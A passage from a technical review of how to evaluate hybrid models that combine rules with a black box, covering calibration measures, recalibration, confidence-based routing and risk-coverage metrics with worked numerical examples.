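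The two components' confidence values therefore have different meanings at first. A rule's confidence of 0.90 means that nine tenths of the training cases it captured had the predicted label, and every new case it captures gets the same value. A black box's confidence of 0.90 is its output for one input, and the model may not be right nine times in ten when it gives that output. Selection may have inflated the rule's confidence, and overfitting may have inflated the black box's by a different amount, so a case deferred to the black box at 0.90 could easily be riskier than a case covered by a rule at 0.85.

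### Expected calibration error

The most common check is expected calibration error, or ECE, which comes from general machine learning. The evaluator sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. For each bin $B_b$, the evaluator then calculates the mean confidence and the share of correct predictions. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

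$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|.
$$

Suppose Model A's rules state 0.92 for every covered case and its black box states 0.82 for every deferred case. The 700 covered cases fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, and the 300 deferred cases into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The rules are right 95% of the time and the black box 75%, so

$$
\text{ECE} = 0.7 \times |0.95-0.92| + 0.3 \times |0.75-0.82| = 0.021 + 0.021 = 0.042.
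$$

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, so it shows the direction of each gap as well as its size. Here the rules are slightly underconfident and the black box is overconfident.

The ECE depends on the width of the bins. With five bins instead of ten, all 1,000 cases fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.89, so the ECE is 0, although the model is the same. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, wider bins can hide calibration error but never add any. Narrower bins hide less, but each contains fewer cases, so its measured accuracy is noisier.

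Sampling noise biases ECE upwards because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling out. In *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, Thompson and Desai (2026) generated predictions that were perfectly calibrated by design, and the ECE approached zero only as the sample grew from ten thousand to ten million.

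The bias is a particular problem for hybrids because the two regions usually differ in size. If a perfectly calibrated black box has 300 deferred cases spread evenly over the five bins between 0.5 and 1, its expected ECE is about 0.04. With only 50 deferred cases, it is about 0.10. Calculating ECE separately for each component may therefore make the smaller region look worse calibrated when it isn't.

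*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) partly corrects the bias in expected calibration error (ECE) by estimating it and subtracting it. A simpler check is to simulate the ECE of a calibrated model. For each test case, the evaluator randomly marks the prediction right with probability equal to the model's stated confidence, and wrong otherwise. The evaluator then calculates ECE from these simulated results and repeats the process many times. If the real ECE lies well within the simulated range, the check has found no evidence of miscalibration.

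### Errors that cancel between components

Finer bins can separate the two components only if they state different confidences. Suppose Model A states 0.89 for every case. All predictions then share a bin however narrow the bins are, and the model is right 89% of the time, so its ECE is exactly 0. Yet the rules are right 95% of the time and the black box 75%. Calculating the gap for each component first, and then weighting by the number of cases, gives

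$$
0.7 \times |0.95 - 0.89| + 0.3 \times |0.75 - 0.89| = 0.042 + 0.042 = 0.084.
$$

Both of Model B's components are right 89% of the time, so if it also states 0.89 for every case, its calibration error is 0 for each component as well as pooled. The two models then have the same pooled ECE, but someone who acts on 100 of Model A's deferred predictions expects 11 errors and gets 25.

Few real hybrids would assign the same confidence to every prediction. But a milder version of the problem arises whenever the components' confidences overlap and, within that range, one component is overconfident and the other underconfident.

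Pooling the predicted classes can hide errors in the same way. ECE as defined above uses only the probability of the predicted label, so overconfidence in "re-offence" predictions can offset underconfidence in "no re-offence" ones. Lane describes class-wise calibration, which prevents this offsetting by checking the probabilities for each class separately.

### Measures without bins

Lane's review lists 82 calibration metrics, and *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) says there is no consensus on the right one. Several recent proposals do not use bins.

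Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, use the Kuiper statistic. To apply it to confidence, the evaluator sorts the predictions by stated confidence $c_i$, writes $z_i = 1$ for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and keeps a running total of the differences:

$$
R_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}(z_i - c_i), \qquad D = \max_j R_j - \min_j R_j,
$$

with $R_0 = 0$. $D$ is the largest net error that builds up over any range of confidence. Its noise level depends on

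$$
\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}.
$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, $D$ averages at most about $1.6\sigma$, which is 0.016 for 1,000 predictions, each with a stated confidence of 0.89. *MCGrad* (2025) uses $D$ to measure the size of the miscalibration and $D/\sigma$ to measure the strength of the evidence for it.

A rule in a hybrid model gives the same confidence to every case it covers, and the arbitrary order of these tied cases can affect the running total. If Model A's confidence is 0.89 for every case and the data file lists the covered cases first, the total climbs to 0.042 before falling back to 0. If the file mixes covered and uncovered cases, the total stays near 0. The evaluator can avoid this artefact by recording the total only at the end of each group of ties.

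Another approach asks how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. This distance from calibration (dCE) is hard to estimate directly, so researchers use the smooth calibration error as a substitute:

$$
\text{smCE} = \sup_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(c)\,(z-c)\big].
$$

Here $w$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that change no faster than $c$ itself. Without that limit on how fast $w$ can change, the formula would give ECE without bins, as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) explains. The two quantities bound each other, according to a result reported in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025):

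$$
\text{smCE} \le \text{dCE} \le 4\sqrt{2\,\text{smCE}}.
$$

The upper bound is loose, since a smooth error of 0.001 is compatible with a distance of up to 0.18. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) still describes the smooth error as essentially the best approximation available, because no method can estimate the true distance much more tightly from the predictions and outcomes alone.

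The smooth error has the advantage of being stable. Suppose Model A's rules state 0.891 instead of 0.89 and its black box states 0.889. ECE without bins then jumps from 0 to 0.083, because the two components no longer share a confidence value. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001, since moving every prediction back to 0.89 would restore perfect calibration. This stability is sensible for a general measure, but it means that a model can have a tiny smooth error and a 14-point gap in the deferred region. Removing the bins does not prevent cancellation between routes, because none of these measures uses the route.

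*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) presents upper bounds on calibration error that hold with a chosen probability. The preferred method adds a small random change to each stated probability, which smooths the relation between confidence and accuracy enough to estimate it. In the paper's tests on artificial data, ordinary ECE did well in three of four cases but failed in the fourth, regardless of the amount of data. However, a bound accurate to 0.01 or 0.02 requires about ten million labelled cases, far more than the 6,150 in COMPAS.

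### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss avoid bins by scoring each prediction separately. For the confidence in a predicted label they are

$$
\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2, \qquad
\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big].
$$

Lower is better for both. Some papers, including Obregon's, add up the squared errors for every class, which doubles the Brier score when there are two classes.

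Both are proper scores, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a group of cases is right with probability $\eta$ and the model states $c$ for all of them, the expected score is

$$
\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2 = (c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta).
$$

The first term penalizes miscalibration and is zero when $c = \eta$. The second is the uncertainty that remains in the group. A model can reduce the second term by separating cases it usually gets right from cases it often gets wrong and stating a different confidence for each. A proper score therefore rewards both calibration and this ability, which is called discrimination.

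Model A illustrates this. Stating 0.89 for every case gives a Brier score of $0.89 \times 0.11 = 0.0979$. If it states 0.95 for covered cases and 0.75 for deferred ones, the score falls to

$$
0.7 \times (0.95 \times 0.05) + 0.3 \times (0.75 \times 0.25) = 0.0895.
$$

The log loss falls from 0.347 to 0.308, but pooled ECE is 0 both before and after, so it doesn't reflect the improvement. Model B also has a Brier score of 0.0979 when its stated confidence is 0.89 throughout, but using a separate confidence for each component would not improve its score, since both would be 0.89.

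A poor model can have a low ECE. In Obregon's tests on random forests, DefragTrees had the lowest ECE of the four rule-extraction methods, at 0.040 against 0.062 for Obregon's own method, but its Brier score was much worse, at 0.351 against 0.210. Across both types of ensemble, its average confidence was 0.72 and it was right 72% of the time, so its confidence was accurate mainly because it was low.

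A wrong prediction made with a confidence of 1.0 adds 1 to the sum of squared errors used in the Brier score, but it makes the log loss infinite. Software therefore caps the log loss penalty, and with the cap Obregon used, the penalty is about 34.5 for each such error. Compared with RuleCOSI+, Obregon's method cut log loss by a median of 72% on random forests, but it cut the Brier score by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in log loss probably came from no longer making predictions with a confidence of 1.0. That improvement is real, but its size depends on the cap, so an evaluator who reports log loss should also state the cap.

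Ciosek and colleagues mention a simulation study in which log loss and the Brier score were better guides to calibration than binned ECE. But neither score measures calibration alone. When both of Model A's components are perfectly calibrated, the rules have a Brier score of 0.0475 and the black box 0.1875, only because the deferred cases are harder. The scores are useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same cases, but not for deciding whether the rules or the black box is better calibrated.

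### Calibration within each route

Good calibration across a whole population doesn't guarantee it in any part of the population. Researchers call the stronger requirement multicalibration: for every confidence $c$ and every group $g$ on a chosen list,

$$
P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{group} = g) = c.
$$

The groups are usually demographic and may overlap. In a hybrid, cases can also be grouped by route, into covered and deferred. Model A fails the requirement by stating 0.89 for everyone, and Model B meets it. Routes and demographic groups can also coincide. The COMPAS rules send everyone under 24 to the forest, so an overconfident forest would affect that whole age group.

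Each rule can also be treated as a group. Obregon measures the gap between stated and observed accuracy for each rule, but only as a description, because many rules have few test cases. Checking each rule can reveal errors that an overall check misses. In the stronger of Ferry and colleagues' two ACS Employment hybrids, if the rules' average accuracy were used as the stated confidence for every rule, that confidence would be well calibrated for the covered region as a whole but 14 points too high for the weakest rule.

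The evaluator can show the result as a separate line for each route on the reliability diagram. Lane describes a similar plot, made by searching the input features for groups whose errors cancel. A hybrid's log already records the route, so no search is needed.

A single summary figure can report either the average error or the worst group's error. For Model A, the average weighted by number of cases is 0.084, while the worst group has an error of 0.14. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses the worst group's binned error, called MaxECE. With many small groups, a plain maximum mostly picks up noise. Guy and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted whether Californian households owned a tablet computer. After they recalibrated it, the overall Kuiper statistic fell from 0.057 to 0.004, but the plain maximum over 1,000 subgroups rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

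Their solution is to divide each group's statistic by its noise level:

$$
M = \max_k \; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k},
$$

where $k$ runs over the groups and $\sigma_0$ belongs to the whole population. In the same example, $M$ fell from 0.057 to 0.017. For Model A at 0.89 throughout, the rules contribute $0.06 \times \sqrt{0.7} = 0.050$ and the black box contributes $0.14 \times \sqrt{0.3} = 0.077$, so $M$ is 0.077. The black box's gap is almost eight times its noise level $\sigma_k$, far too large to be chance.

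For hybrids with high transparency, the weighting makes a large gap on deferred cases look small. If only 5% of cases were deferred, the same 14-point gap would count as just 0.031. With only two routes, reporting $D_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for each is better than relying on $M$ alone.

### Recalibrating the whole model or each component

If stated confidence is wrong, the developer can often correct it without retraining. Recalibration learns a function that turns stated confidence into observed accuracy, using the separate calibration set. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number $T$. For two classes it replaces $c$ with $c'$, where

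$$
\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.
$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5 without changing the predicted label. Platt scaling fits a slope and a shift. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, which is more flexible but needs more data. Isotonic regression produced the improvement described above for Californian households, and Guy and colleagues recommend it as a baseline.

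Obregon tried temperature scaling on RuleCOSI+ rules for six datasets, using a fifth of each dataset for calibration. With random forests, the average log loss fell from 1.14 to 0.29 and the expected calibration error fell from 0.057 to 0.045. But class-wise calibration error rose from 0.037 to 0.052, so the separate class probabilities became less accurate.

A correction for the whole hybrid can fail in a similar way if it uses only the stated confidence. If Model A states 0.89 for every case, the correction gives every case the same value, so it can't give covered cases 0.95 and deferred cases 0.75. It has to use the route as well, and the simplest way to do this is to fit a separate correction for each component. The black box's correction should use only deferred cases, because its confidence may be accurate on easy covered cases but not on the cases it decides.

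Separate corrections split the calibration set, and the deferred part may be too small. A rough calculation shows when it is worth doing. Suppose the black box is right with probability $p$ on deferred cases, and a pooled correction would state a value that is wrong by $d$. Using the pooled value adds $d^2$ to its expected Brier score. Estimating $p$ from $n$ deferred calibration cases instead adds $p(1-p)/n$ on average, because of sampling error. The separate estimate is therefore better when

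$$
n > \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}.
$$

For Model A, $p = 0.75$ and $d = 0.14$, so ten deferred cases are enough. If the pooled value were off by only 3 points, the estimate would require more than 200. These figures are for estimating a single constant, which discards any differences the black box can detect between deferred cases. Temperature or Platt scaling is therefore usually preferable, and isotonic regression is preferable only when there are many deferred cases.

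The developer doesn't know $d$, but can compromise by using the m-estimate again with the pooled accuracy as the prior guess. Suppose the black box is right on 37 of 50 deferred calibration cases, an accuracy of 0.74, and the pooled accuracy is 0.89. Counting the pooled accuracy as 20 imaginary cases gives an estimate of $(37 + 20 \times 0.89)/70 = 0.78$. With more deferred cases, the estimate would move closer to the black box's own accuracy. The same method works for individual rules, with the accuracy of the whole covered region as the prior guess.

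### When confidence decides the route

In hybrids that route cases by rule conditions, recalibration changes only the stated confidence. Other hybrids use confidence to choose which component handles each case, so miscalibration can also send cases to the wrong component.

Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) built one of these in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*. FOLD-R++ learns general rules with exceptions, such as "no heart disease if these test results hold, unless the patient has this type of chest pain". The black box and the rules both predict a label for every case. The hybrid uses the black box's label if the black box's confidence is above 0.6, and otherwise uses the label from the rules. The rules therefore decide the black box's low-confidence cases, which reverses the usual idea of giving easy cases to the rules.

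They tested four kinds of black box on five medical and biological datasets of 303 to 704 records, with ten random splits for each combination. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three of the four kinds, before and after adding the rules. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes. SVM stands for support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes.

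| Dataset | Rules alone | SVM | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.3 | 63.5 → 71.3* | 80.9 → 80.2 | 79.4 → 79.4 |
| Autism screening | 93.4 | 72.6 → 94.0* | 97.5 → 97.7 | 97.4 → 96.1* |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 95.2 → 95.4 | 93.6 → 94.4* | 96.4 → 95.5* |
| Ecoli proteins | 95.2 | 57.1 → 87.5* | 92.5 → 94.7* | 96.3 → 96.5 |
| Kidney disease | 62.0 | 91.4 → 93.1* | 95.3 → 95.5 | 100.0 → 99.9 |

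The largest gains came where the black box was weak. In two of those cases, the SVM on heart disease and on Ecoli proteins, the rules alone were more accurate than the hybrid. Adding the rules to the random forest significantly reduced accuracy on two datasets. The tests somewhat overstate significance because the ten random splits share many of the same records.

The fourth black box, k-nearest neighbours, predicts by a vote among the most similar training cases. Adding the rules never changed its accuracy on any dataset, probably because the software uses five neighbours by default. With two classes, the winning class gets at least three of the five votes, so confidence never falls below 0.6. With seven neighbours, a class could win with four votes, a confidence of 0.57, and the rules would start to decide some cases. Whether the rules or the black box decided a case would then depend on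 how many neighbours vote, even if the predictions had not become less reliable.

Wielinga and Heyninck measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (an average of precision and recall), but not calibration, although one of their examples suggests that they should have. An SVM wrongly predicted autism with a confidence of 0.01, so the rules overrode it. With two classes, the more probable label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so 0.01 can't be that label's probability. The software may have reported the probability of one fixed class, or calculated the label and the probability in separate steps that disagreed. The override was correct in this case, but the same fault could also cause a good prediction to be discarded. Before testing a router like this, an evaluator should confirm that the number the router compares with the threshold is the probability of the predicted label.

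An overconfident black box can keep cases away from the hybrid's rules. Suppose the black box assigns a confidence of 0.70 to a group of cases but labels only 58% of them correctly. If the threshold is between 0.58 and 0.70, the hybrid keeps the black box's labels. Temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ would lower the confidence to 0.58, and the rules would decide the whole group instead. Temperature scaling never changes the black box's own labels, but here it could change the hybrid's labels, transparency and accuracy. The developer should therefore recalibrate the black box before choosing the threshold, and the evaluator should measure both components again afterwards.

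Whether the switch helps depends on how accurate the rules are on those cases. A rule's precision on all the training cases it matches could be a poor guide, because this router uses the rule only when the black box has low confidence. On the autism data, the rules were right 93.4% of the time overall, yet using them for the random forest's uncertain cases lowered accuracy. The rules' confidence should therefore come from calibration cases on which the black box's confidence fell below the threshold.

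## Checking that confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones

If Models A and B state a confidence of 0.89 for every case, both are perfectly calibrated overall. But a reviewer with time to recheck only 100 of the 1,000 predictions would have to pick them at random, because they all have the same confidence, and would find about 11 of the 110 errors. To find more errors, the reviewer needs confidence to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

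A model can also be badly calibrated but rank its predictions perfectly, for example if it assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every right prediction and 0.55 to every wrong one. Calibration depends on the values of the confidence scores, which don't affect the ranking as long as their order stays the same.

Recalibration therefore usually leaves the ranking unchanged. With two classes, temperature scaling never reorders the predictions. With more classes it can reorder them slightly, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They tested three neural networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the calibration error but had little effect on the ranking. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, because averaging can reorder the cases.

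### Rejecting the least confident predictions first

The standard test sorts the test predictions from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. Write $e_{(i)} = 1$ if the $i$-th prediction in this order is wrong and 0 if it is right. After $k$ of the $n$ predictions, the acceptance rate is $k/n$ and the selective error is

$$
R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.
$$

Plotting selective error against acceptance rate gives the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" is the papers' word for the acceptance rate. If confidence is useful, the curve is low on the left and rises to the overall error rate on the right. If confidence carries no information, the expected curve is flat. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average height:

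$$
\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.
$$

Lower is better. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information with accuracy on the vertical axis and the rejected share on the horizontal axis.

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the model makes any errors, because high acceptance rates include some of them. For a model with accuracy $p$, a perfect ranking gives zero selective error up to an acceptance rate of $p$, and a selective error of $1 - p/a$ at any higher rate $a$. For an accuracy of 89%, the smallest possible AURC is about 0.006. Some papers subtract this minimum and report the excess, called E-AURC.

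The minimum usually cannot be reached, because no confidence score can separate right predictions from wrong ones on contradictory records like those in the ACS Employment data. Rabanser and Papernot separate the noise from such records from other causes of the excess, including a classifier that is too simple, a poor ranking and a small test set. A high E-AURC alone does not show which of these causes the developer should fix.

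In a hybrid, the order of tied cases within a rule can affect AURC, as it can the Kuiper statistic. Suppose the most confident rule captures 50 of 1,000 test cases and gets one wrong. That error adds 0.0075 to the AURC if the data file lists it first among the 50, but only 0.0030 if the file lists it last. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this by using the expected selective error when tied cases are ordered at random. The error then adds 0.0040 wherever it appears in the file.

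### Comparing pairs of predictions

Another way to measure the ranking is to pick one correct and one wrong prediction at random and check which has the higher confidence. The failure AUROC is the probability that it is the correct one, with ties counted as half:

$$
\text{AUROC}_f = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).
$$

Here $s$ is the confidence. A value of 1 means every correct prediction ranks above every error, and a random order would give 0.5.

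The ordinary AUROC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, such as re-offenders and everyone else. The failure AUROC measures how well the classifier's confidence separates correct predictions from errors, so a model can score well on one and badly on the other. The failure AUROC also doesn't depend on how many errors there are, so a model that is right 60% of the time can have the same score as one that is right 89% of the time.

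### The 2024 criticism of AURC

AURC takes both accuracy and ranking into account, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that it gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. The cause is the division by $k$. An error at rank $t$ raises the selective error at every later point on the curve, and it raises it most where few predictions have been accepted. Its total contribution is

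$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.
$$

With 1,000 predictions, an error in first place counts almost eleven times as much as one in 500th place.

Their alternative replaces selective error with generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by all $n$ cases instead of by the $k$ accepted ones. The area under that curve is AUGRC. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. AUGRC also has a simple formula in terms of accuracy and failure AUROC:

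$$
\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.
$$

The second term is the AUGRC under a perfect ranking, and the first is the increase caused by an imperfect one. AUGRC lies between 0 and 0.5, and it falls when accuracy or failure AUROC rises while the other stays fixed. It is the share of all cases that the model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over acceptance rates. It also equals half the probability that, of two random cases, both are errors or the only error has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues omit the half in their verbal description, but their formula is correct.

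AURC doesn't always improve when accuracy and ranking do. An invented example with 20 predictions per model shows this:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors (1 = most confident) | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 11 to 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.125 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.094 |

Model P is more accurate and has the higher failure AUROC, but AURC favours Model Q because of P's one error in first place.

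Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They compared two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. One method had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC than the other, but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors were among roughly the most confident quarter of its predictions, and these four raised its AURC considerably. Many of the photographs that led to such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the data.

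To see how often the choice of measure matters, they ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets with each measure. The top three scores differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. Both measures gave stable rankings across 500 resamples of each test set, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The experiment doesn't test which measure leads to better decisions, so the case for preferring AUGRC rests on the argument about weights.

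### Later work and current practice

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, mention the criticism but keep AURC and study how to estimate it. They show that, with unlimited data, AURC is an ordinary error rate in which each case has the weight

$$
\alpha = -\ln(1-G),
$$

where $G$ is the share of cases with confidence no higher than its own. The weights average 1. A case at the median has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. This makes the emphasis on confident errors explicit without removing it.

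They also prove that the usual estimate is biased in small samples but approaches the true value as the sample grows. The weights are least certain for the most confident cases. With 300 test cases, the standard error of the weight is about 0.5 at the 99th percentile, compared with less than 0.1 at the median. This is a practical drawback for a hybrid with a small deferred region, because the errors that affect AURC most have the weights that are hardest to estimate.

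AURC remains the common choice. Rabanser and Papernot discuss AUGRC but report E-AURC. In 2026, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* both use AURC, though their subjects are very different. Several papers also give figures for particular acceptance rates. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific questions, gives the selective error at 80% and 90% acceptance. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, instead fixes the error rate and reports how many predictions the model can accept. It also compares AURC with the value for random rejection, which equals the overall error rate.

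These extra figures are useful because the area alone doesn't show where on the curve a method does well. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have a lower area than another because it does well at 50–70% acceptance, yet still be worse at 80%. A developer who already knows the acceptance rate can compare methods directly by their selective error at that rate, and the dispute over weights then hardly matters. Traub and colleagues recommend selective error for this purpose and intend AUGRC for comparing methods across all thresholds.

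AURC in its usual form also treats all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of language models, proves that one system can have a better AURC than another that is more useful once the severity of different errors is counted. In the COMPAS example, wrongly predicting re-offence and wrongly predicting none have different consequences. An evaluator who can assign a severity weight to each kind of error can use those weights in place of $e_{(i)}$, but the AUGRC formula above applies only when every error counts as 1.

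### Using the route as the confidence signal

Even if a hybrid states no probabilities, its route may say something about reliability. Suppose a user trusts every rule prediction more than every black-box prediction and makes no finer distinction. The failure AUROC is then

$$
\text{AUROC}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{errors deferred}}{\text{all errors}} - \frac{\text{correct predictions deferred}}{\text{all correct predictions}}\right).
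$$

The black box makes 75 of Model A's 110 errors and 225 of its 890 correct predictions, so the failure AUROC is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.682 - 0.253) = 0.7145$. For Model B the two shares are 33/110 and 267/890, which are both exactly 0.3, and the failure AUROC is 0.5. Putting these into the formula for AUGRC gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.2855 \times 0.89 \times 0.11 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.11)^2 = 0.034,\\
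\text{B:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0.89 \times 0.11 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.11)^2 = 0.055.
\end{aligned}
$$

The area under Model A's curve matches the first figure. Generalized risk rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.035 as the user accepts the rule predictions, then in a second straight line to 0.11 as the user accepts the rest. The areas under these lines are 0.01225 and 0.02175, which add up to 0.034.

Keeping only the rule predictions gives an error rate of 5% for Model A and 11% for Model B. For Model B, this discards 30% of the predictions without making the remaining ones more reliable.

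Real hybrids vary between these two patterns. Heile and colleagues don't report failure AUROC, but it can be roughly calculated from their published averages for multistage defer trees. The models below defer at most 25% of test cases to XGBoost.

| Dataset | Share of cases deferred | Share of errors deferred | Approximate failure AUROC of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 19% | 83% | 0.83 |
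| Shopping | 20% | 64% | 0.74 |
| Bike | 15% | 57% | 0.72 |
| Adult | 22% | 49% | 0.66 |
| Rl | 14% | 18% | 0.52 |
| COMPAS | 12% | 14% | 0.51 |

On Phishing, a user who rechecked the fifth of cases that were deferred would see about five sixths of the errors. On COMPAS and Rl, the route is barely better than chance at separating right predictions from wrong ones. About a third of all predictions on COMPAS are wrong but the deferral rate is low, so the failure AUROC there would be only about 0.69 even if every deferred prediction were an error.

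### Deferring is not abstaining

When a model abstains, it makes no prediction, and a person or another system has to handle the case. A hybrid that defers to its black box still makes a prediction, which can be wrong. If Model A abstained on its 300 deferred cases, it would avoid 75 errors but lose 225 correct predictions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the person or other system would handle those cases.

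The literature often uses "deferral" for both. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a text classifier that answers yes, no or "TBD", and calls a TBD answer deferral. A TBD case may go to a human reviewer or prompt a search for more evidence, so in the terms used here the classifier abstains. It learns to answer TBD from labelled examples of insufficient evidence, and its operator can also set a confidence threshold below which a yes or no becomes TBD.

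A hybrid's router usually has a different goal. In Heile and colleagues' method, a leaf of the tree defers if the black box's errors plus a penalty for each deferred case come to less than the errors of the best single label. Take two leaves with 100 training cases each and a penalty of 0.05 per deferred case:

| | Errors with the best label | Errors by the black box | Cost of deferring | Decision |
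|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 40 | 39 | 39 + 5 = 44 | Predict |
| Leaf 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Defer |

The tree handles the cases that no model can predict well, and the black box handles those it predicts almost perfectly. A user who trusted the tree's predictions first would therefore accept predictions with a 40% error rate before those with a 2% error rate. The router is still working as intended, because it uses the black box only where it helps enough to justify the loss of transparency.

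Heile and colleagues also tested a router that does use uncertainty, deferring whenever a logistic regression gave a probability close to 0.5. On the four datasets where they plotted the comparison, their trees were more accurate at the same deferral rate. But trees can fit patterns that logistic regression can't, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the routing.

To find out whether a router sends away the uncertain cases, an evaluator can compare its order with an order by confidence:

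1. Fix the hybrid's predictions, so that only the order differs.
2. Keep the predictions on covered cases and count the errors. For Model A this accepts 700 cases with 35 errors.
3. Rank all 1,000 predictions by confidence, accept the top 700 and count the errors again. If the cut falls within a group of ties, use the group's average error rate for the part accepted.
4. Compare the cases that only one of the two orders accepts.

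Suppose Model A's rules differ in confidence and the two orders share 600 of their 700 accepted cases. The router also accepts 100 doubtful rule predictions, of which 18 are wrong. The order by confidence replaces these with 100 black-box predictions, of which 4 are wrong. Its selective error is therefore $(35-18+4)/700 = 3\%$, compared with 5% for the router. On the exchanged cases, the error rates differ by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

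In that case a user who wants to abstain should set a confidence threshold and not rely on the route. If the router's order is better instead, the route contains information that the stated confidence lacks, and the developer can use it when recalibrating. Rabanser and Papernot describe a more general check, which is to train a separate model to predict whether each prediction is right. If that model ranks predictions on new data better than the stated confidence does, the ranking can be improved.

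### Merging two confidence scales

Ranking predictions by confidence is only fair if a given confidence value corresponds to the same accuracy for both components. Suppose Model A's rules assign a confidence of 0.92 to every case. The black box assigns higher confidence to the easier half of its cases than to the harder half, but it is overconfident on both.

| | Cases | Errors | Stated confidence | Confidence after separate recalibration |
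|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 700 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Black box, easier half | 150 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Black box, harder half | 150 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Ranking the predictions by stated confidence puts all 300 black-box predictions ahead of every rule prediction. The first 300 accepted predictions have an error rate of 25%, and the failure AUROC is 0.32, which is worse than a random order. Recalibrating the rules and the black box separately puts the rule predictions first. The expected error rate of the first 300 is then 5%, the failure AUROC rises to 0.75, and AUGRC falls from 0.073 to 0.031.

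Neither component ranks its own cases better than before. The failure AUROC is 0.70 within the black box in both versions, and 0.5 within the rules because all their cases tie in confidence. But 59% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction have one case from each component, and the mismatch between the components' confidence scales had put most of those pairs in the wrong order.

A single correction for the whole hybrid can't fix this if it never reverses the order of the stated confidences. Isotonic regression on the pooled cases would assign about 0.89 to both the rules and the harder half, and 0.90 to the easier half. The hybrid would then be almost perfectly calibrated overall, but its failure AUROC would be only 0.51.

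The same problem can arise without a hybrid. The Pap smear study split its data into five parts and fitted a different temperature for each. The study warns that pooling the predictions mixes confidence values from different scales, so the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs.

The evaluator should therefore draw a risk-coverage curve for each component before drawing a joint one. The horizontal axis is the share of the component's own cases that are accepted, so a mismatch between the scales has no effect. In the example above, the rules' curve is flat at 5%. The black box's curve stays at 10% until half of its cases are accepted, then rises to 25%.

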